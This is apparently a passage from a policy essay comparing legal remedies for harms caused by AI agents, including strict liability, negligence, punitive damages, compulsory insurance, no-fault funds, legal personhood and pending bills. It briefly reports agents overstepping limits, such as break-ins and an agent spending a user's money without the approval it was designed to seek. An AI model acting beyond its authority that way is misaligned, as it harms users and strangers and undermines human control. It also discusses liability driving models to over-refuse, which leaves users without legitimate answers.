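Keith Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, argued in July 2026 that advanced AI meets the standard for strict liability. Developers themselves say that their models are getting better at hacking and that their safeguards will always be imperfect. Porcaro compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which is sometimes necessary but can throw debris where nobody expected it. Under his approach, a court might hold the company that hosted a model and the model's user jointly liable, and a jury would not have to decide what careful AI research looks like.

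He admits that the argument "isn't a slam-dunk". Courts have traditionally applied the rule to activities that threaten injury or property damage, but the break-ins mostly involved data and money. He thinks courts could extend the rule, especially where an attack causes physical harm, and suggests that state legislatures could write it into law.

Paul Ohm wants Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, and Gabriel Weil favours it because negligence leaves some victims without a claim. Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose it without new legislation.

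Case law supports Calo's doubt. Courts have generally refused to impose this form of strict liability on sellers of dangerous things. In 1985, for example, Oregon's highest court held that the danger must lie in the activity itself, not in its improper use. The Third Restatement also excludes activities in common use, and Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous abilities will soon be common as more companies develop them. In April 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark predicted that open-source Chinese models would match his company's newest hacking abilities within 18 months.

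The first line of cases would not protect OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because it was running the agents and had sold nothing. Testing how well agents can hack is also still uncommon, and the record of 2026 suggests that the risk is high. The third factor is the difficulty, because a test network with no route to the internet would have prevented the break-ins. A court could therefore decide that reasonable care removes most of the danger and that negligence is the right rule.

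For released models, Ramakrishnan mainly objects that developers would bear every cost but receive only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, the developer would make the model refuse far too often, and patients with ordinary questions would go without answers. He suspects that liability has driven useful vaccines off the market in the same way.

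Weil replies that governments should subsidize useful AI directly and leave the developer to pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a general grant would not change the decision about medicine doses, because the developer would take the money and still have a reason to make its model refuse to answer. Only a subsidy for each useful answer would help, and no legislature could administer that.

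His objection is convincing for information, which users can put to good or bad purposes. It is much weaker against a rule limited to agents' own break-ins, thefts and deletions, since few people benefit when an agent enters a stranger's server. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability for clear malfunctions would largely avoid the problem, but he still prefers negligence, partly because of what happens when a developer cannot pay.

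### When the harm is larger than the company

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. Without precautions, the chance of that harm is 2 per cent. A basic safety regime costing $10 million cuts the chance to 1 per cent, an advanced one costing $50 million cuts it to 0.5 per cent, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million cuts it to 0.1 per cent.

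The developer can lose only what it owns. If C is the cost of the safety regime and P the remaining probability of disaster, its expected cost under strict liability is

C + P × $5 billion,

while the expected harm to everyone else is P × $200 billion.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
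| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Society would be better off with the comprehensive regime than the advanced one, because it costs $150 million more and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. But a developer that cares only about its own money would stop at the basic regime, because the advanced one would cost it $40 million more and save it only $25 million. Strict liability gives the developer no further reason to be careful, since it loses the same amount in insolvency whether the victims lose $5 billion or $200 billion.

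Under negligence, a careful developer might owe no damages. If it adopts the advanced regime and is sure that a jury would accept this as reasonable, its total cost is $50 million, less than the $60 million it would expect to pay if it chose the basic regime and a jury found that careless. On these figures, the advanced regime is cheaper whenever the developer expects a better than 60 per cent chance of persuading the jury. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can use the prospect of avoiding liability to argue for precautions, whereas strict liability would weaken their case.

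His own figures do not support his view that negligence liability also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. That regime costs $200 million even if it guarantees victory in court, so the developer would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. A jury that weighed costs and benefits correctly would also call the advanced regime careless, because the next step up was worth its cost. Negligence liability improves the result only if jurors are somewhat lenient.

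The largest developers are worth far more than $5 billion, so the example applies to smaller companies or larger disasters. In these cases, Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough and that governments need to check developers' precautions before harm occurs.

### Punitive damages

Punitive damages are an extra award meant to punish and deter. Weil would use them to make a developer pay for a catastrophic risk while it still has money. If a small accident revealed a much larger danger, the court would increase the award to account for that danger.

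Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless release has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $1 million loss and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 million. No court could collect $1 trillion afterwards, so courts would have to charge for that risk when the smaller accident happens. Because only one in ten such releases causes the smaller accident, the punitive award would have to be $10 million.

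Present law makes such awards difficult. Punitive damages usually require an evil motive or reckless indifference to others' rights, a requirement Weil would drop. The US Supreme Court has also held that awards of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, so the $10 million award in the example is already at the limit. Jurors would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about such risks. The idea is more practical when a company's own records contain an estimate of the danger.

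### Compulsory insurance and no-fault funds

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay judgments and give insurers a reason to inspect developers. In the $200 billion example, if premiums match the risk, strict liability would make the developer choose the advanced regime once $8 billion was available to pay victims, and the comprehensive regime only above $37.5 billion. By comparison, American nuclear operators, who have had to insure themselves since 1957, have a combined pool of about $16 billion.

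Insurance is more realistic for ordinary losses. If deployers had been required to carry $1 million or $2 million of cover for agents with access to other people's records, that insurance would have paid for most of the losses described so far, provided the victims had valid claims. The requirement would not make anyone liable who is not liable now. Insurers would also have to stop excluding AI from their policies, and volunteers who publish free agent software would need an exemption.

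The AI LEAD Act's official summary and the Future of Life Institute's bill include no insurance requirement. Weil has proposed one that rises with the danger of a model's abilities.

Haykel's "net" is a no-fault fund that would compensate victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. He describes how OpenAI's early agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before buying anything. Few people would sue over $31, and such failures can happen even when the developer was not grossly careless. A fund paid for by a small charge on each agent subscription could settle thousands of similar claims cheaply. It would do little to deter carelessness unless careless companies paid more. Ramakrishnan also questions why a public compensation scheme should cover people injured by AI but not those injured in other ways.

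### Making the agent a legal person

A more radical reform would let a victim sue the agent itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", but the Commission did not propose this. Some American states, including Idaho and Utah, have barred legal personhood for AI, and the Future of Life Institute's bill would do the same.

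Legal personhood would make an AI agent a possible defendant when no human intended a break-in. It would not provide money to compensate victims, because an agent owns only what its owner gives it. A legislature could require the owner to set aside funds or buy insurance without making the agent a person. Personhood would also tempt companies to argue that the agent alone was at fault, as Air Canada did with its chatbot.

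The strongest case for legal personhood is an agent that has no traceable owner, rents its own computers and pays for them from its own cryptocurrency account. But courts have long let people with claims against a ship sue the ship itself and have it sold, and a legislature could allow similar claims against an agent's account without making the agent a legal person.

### Gaps and proposals compared

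The table leaves out Trahan's draft because its terms may still change, and the RISE Act because it would close none of these gaps. "Strict liability" here means a statute that would apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to advanced AI.

| Gap | AI LEAD Act | Hawley-Murphy bill | Future of Life Institute bill | Warner's bill | Strict liability | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
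| A state may not treat software as a product | Closes it | Offers a separate claim | Closes it for frontier models | No | Offers a separate claim | No |
| Nobody sold the agent | Probably closes it | Closes it for hacking | Perhaps | No | Closes it | No |
| Fault or a defect is hard to prove | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps, through records | Helps, through records | Closes it | No |
| No person intended the break-in | Offers a separate claim | Closes it | Offers a separate claim | No | Offers a separate claim | No |
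| The loss is purely financial | Depends on its definition of harm | Helps with clean-up costs | No | No | No | No |
| Contracts limit what the victim recovers | Closes most of it | No | Closes it | Helps the agent's user | No | No |
| An agent exceeds its user's authority | Only if the agent was defective | Only for hacking | Only if the agent was defective | Records the authority but does not allocate the loss | Only if the harm is of the dangerous kind | No |
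| The responsible company cannot pay | Deployer may pay instead | No | Other companies may pay instead | No | No | Closes it up to the policy limit |
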